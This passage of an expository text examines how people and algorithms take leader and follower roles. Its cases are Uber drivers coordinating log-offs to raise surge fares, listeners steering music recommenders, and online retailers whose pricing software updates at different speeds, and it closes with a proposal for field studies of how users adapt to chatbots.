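If the drivers take turns being among the ten who stay offline, each averages £22.50 an hour instead of £20. But a driver whose turn it is can earn £29 by logging back on, which costs the other thirty a total of £30. A driver who logs off alone just loses £20. Like the loan applicants who game a bank's rule, the drivers can therefore lead only if they coordinate, which the forum helps them do.

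Drivers who stay offline "until surge" also face a timing problem. If everyone returns as soon as the fare rises, and the algorithm reacts instantly, the fare drops back to £10. The drivers gain only if some of them stay offline or they can accept rides at the higher fare before it falls. A slow algorithm would help drivers who plan to return together, much as people in the laboratory could profit from a program's slow return to the market.

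Drivers can also influence the software individually. Many dislike UberPOOL, in which they pick up several passengers heading the same way. One driver wrote that the UberPOOL requests stopped after two or three days of ignoring them. The driver guessed that Uber meant this as a punishment, but the driver had wanted the requests to stop. The person in Game B does the same thing by refusing to do things the robot's way until the robot adapts.

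The interviews in London and New York and the 1,012 forum posts show that some drivers anticipate how the algorithm will respond, but not how many logged off, for how long, or what happened to the fare. A driver who urges others to stay offline may log back on before they do. *The Uber Game* draws on a larger sample of 9,355 forum threads, and Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, add interviews with Uber executives and engineers. More posts and interviews could show how common the idea is, but testing whether it works would require records of log-offs and fares.

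### Listeners who click to shape later recommendations

A recommender is a program that chooses songs, videos or products for a user based on what the user did before. Its designers usually assume that a click shows what the user thinks of that item, but a user who looks ahead may also consider how the click will affect later recommendations. Suppose a listener would get a value of 1 from playing a catchy song, but the recommender would then choose ten similar songs worth 0.3 each. If the listener skipped it, the next ten songs would be more varied and worth 0.5 each. Playing the song brings a total of 4 and skipping it brings 5, so the listener is better off skipping a song they like.

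Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 of them after excluding technical failures, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, a third of participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third read nothing about how it learned.

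Participants who had read about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The first group gave 2.9 more ratings than people who had read nothing, and the second group gave 3.0 fewer. Expecting recommendations added 3.6 ratings, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on other controls such as pause.

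People might have rated more songs because they thought the experimenters wanted it. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions about listening time didn't mention ratings, yet ratings fell, and that nobody had suggested using the other controls. This is a good argument against simple obedience, but people who expect something for themselves at the end may just take more interest in the player and click on everything more.

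Cen and colleagues also found no significant sign that the two effects reinforced each other, which they call surprising. If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, learning that ratings matter should affect them more when they expect recommendations. One possible explanation for the result is that people bring habits from services such as Spotify, where rating songs does affect what they hear. The experiment therefore shows clearly that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but it gives less clear evidence about whether people were planning ahead at the time.

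The experiment also does not show whether such planning works, because the music player played songs at random throughout both sessions so that everyone heard comparable music. It measured how the would-be leader behaves, without a real follower that adapted in response.

In a survey afterwards, participants described what they do on real platforms. One approved a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk, and others kept several accounts or used private browsing to hide what they watched. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clear cases of acting to influence later recommendations. This is a rough estimate, averaged over ten runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall it.

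### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Online shops provide better measurements of speed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies retailers whose software updates prices at different frequencies. The 2021 version of the article uses about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers, from April 2018 to October 2019. The last two columns below come from a model fitted to the retailers' prices and approximate market shares. The fourth column is calculated from the model's prices.

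| Retailer | Updates prices | Price above A's, observed | Price above A's if all chose simultaneously | Profit gain from differences in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – | – | 22.0% |
| B | Within the hour | 7% | 2% | 6.4% |
| C | Daily | 10% | 8% | 11.1% |
| D | Weekly | 28% | 32% | 4.5% |
| E | Weekly | 33% | 36% | 3.8% |

In the model, the slower retailers lead by raising their prices, and the faster ones follow but undercut them. Average prices rise by about 5% and the retailers' combined profits by nearly 10%. Customers lose about 4% of their surplus (what the products are worth to them minus what they pay). All five retailers gain, and A, the fastest, gains most. This agrees with the earlier price game, in which following was the better role.

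The fourth column suggests that the observed price gaps are weak evidence for this account. Even with simultaneous pricing, which removes the effect of differences in speed, the model has D and E charging about a third more than A, because more of their customers don't consider buying elsewhere.

The timing of price changes is better evidence. D can change its prices just after midnight on Sunday, but in most weeks it doesn't change a given product's price. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a price with weeks in which it didn't. In the 72 hours after a change by D, A made about 0.8 extra changes to the price of the same product, 13% more than its average for that length of time. B made 0.3 extra changes, or 34% more. If all the retailers were reacting to the same news, such as a rise in wholesale costs, A and B should usually have changed their prices before Sunday, and they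 didn't. A manufacturer's promotion that began on a Sunday could still produce this pattern.

The replies took two or three days to appear in full, which matters for how much the slow retailer can gain. Brown and MacKay illustrate their theory with two firms that have no costs and each sell `1 − own price + other's price`. Their formulas give these results when customers arrive evenly through the week:

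| Fast firm replies | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not until next week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After three days | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

If the faster firm takes three days to reply, the slow firm raises its price only about half as much as it would if the reply were immediate. The fitted model of the five retailers assumes that faster firms reply before their slower rivals sell much, so it may overstate the effect of speed.

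The two-firm example also shows why a firm might choose to remain slow. If both firms update equally often, each earns 1. Either could earn more by slowing down, though its rival would gain even more.

The players in this study are all firms, and their customers pay the higher prices but aren't players themselves. The study supports the idea that differences in speed can create leaders and followers, but it can't show how a person would respond to an artificial partner that adapts faster or slower than they do.

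### How to tell who is leading

Each of these cases fits a leader-follower model, but the researchers measured different parts of it:

| | Drivers | Listeners | Retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Drivers who log off; intention reported, coordination not measured | Listener; behaviour measured | Slower retailer; foresight assumed |
| Follower | Pricing algorithm; reply not measured | Recommender; reply assumed | Faster retailer; reply measured |
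| Adaptation rates | Assumed | One change by listeners measured; recommender's rate assumed | Measured |
| Payoffs | Assumed | Assumed | Prices measured; profits estimated |

Even measuring how a firm responds to its rival's price doesn't prove that the firm is following. In the two-firm example, the best response to a rival's price of `p` is `(1 + p)/2`. If both firms instead commit to charging `1 + p/3`, each ends up charging 1.5 and earning 1.5, which maximizes their combined profit. Under either rule, a firm raises its price when its rival does. Brown and MacKay note that without detailed knowledge of demand, an outsider can't distinguish such a commitment from an ordinary competitive reaction. A fast retailer that seems to follow may therefore be leading through its rule, like the machine in the third cursor experiment.

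The drivers' log-offs may have other explanations. They could be a form of collective bargaining, aimed at the company rather than the algorithm. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* describes drivers' defiance as a way to reclaim autonomy, which they might value even if fares didn't change. Some drivers may log off at the same time every day out of habit. Others may stop work when fares are low, or switch to a better-paying app. Most of the drivers in the Warwick summary also worked for rival platforms.

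Records of when each driver logged on and off, along with fares and passenger requests, would help to separate these explanations. It would help even more if Uber switched off surge pricing in some randomly chosen areas and told the drivers there:

| Explanation | Pattern in the records | After surge pricing is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the algorithm | Drivers leave together at fares they usually accept, and return when the fare rises | Log-offs stop |
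| Collective bargaining | Drivers stay off after the fare rises, until the company makes a concession | Log-offs continue |
| Habit | Drivers leave at the same times whatever the fare | Log-offs continue, at least at first |
| Plain price response | Drivers leave separately, after fares fall or a rival app offers more | Drivers still leave when pay is low |

The records would also have to cover a long enough period, because the roles can differ between timescales. Over months, Uber leads by committing to a pricing rule, and drivers adapt by learning when to log off. Within an evening, the drivers lead by logging off, and the fare adjusts. If Uber changes the rule in response to the log-offs, the drivers may have led over the longer period too, though perhaps not to an outcome they like. In the Warwick summary, one driver warned that Uber would find out about the log-offs, and another replied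 that it already knew. To tell who was adapting to whom, researchers would need the dates when Uber changed its rule.

Researchers could use the same approach to test the user-chatbot model outside the laboratory. Some language-model assistants remember earlier conversations, and their developers also update them. Researchers could record how users reword their requests over several months and when the assistant's behaviour changes. They could also switch off the memory for a random group of users and tell them so. If those users stopped correcting answers they didn't need again, they had probably been trying to teach the assistant. Users who kept using wording that had worked before would be adapting to the assistant. The researchers would still have to ask users how satisfied they were.
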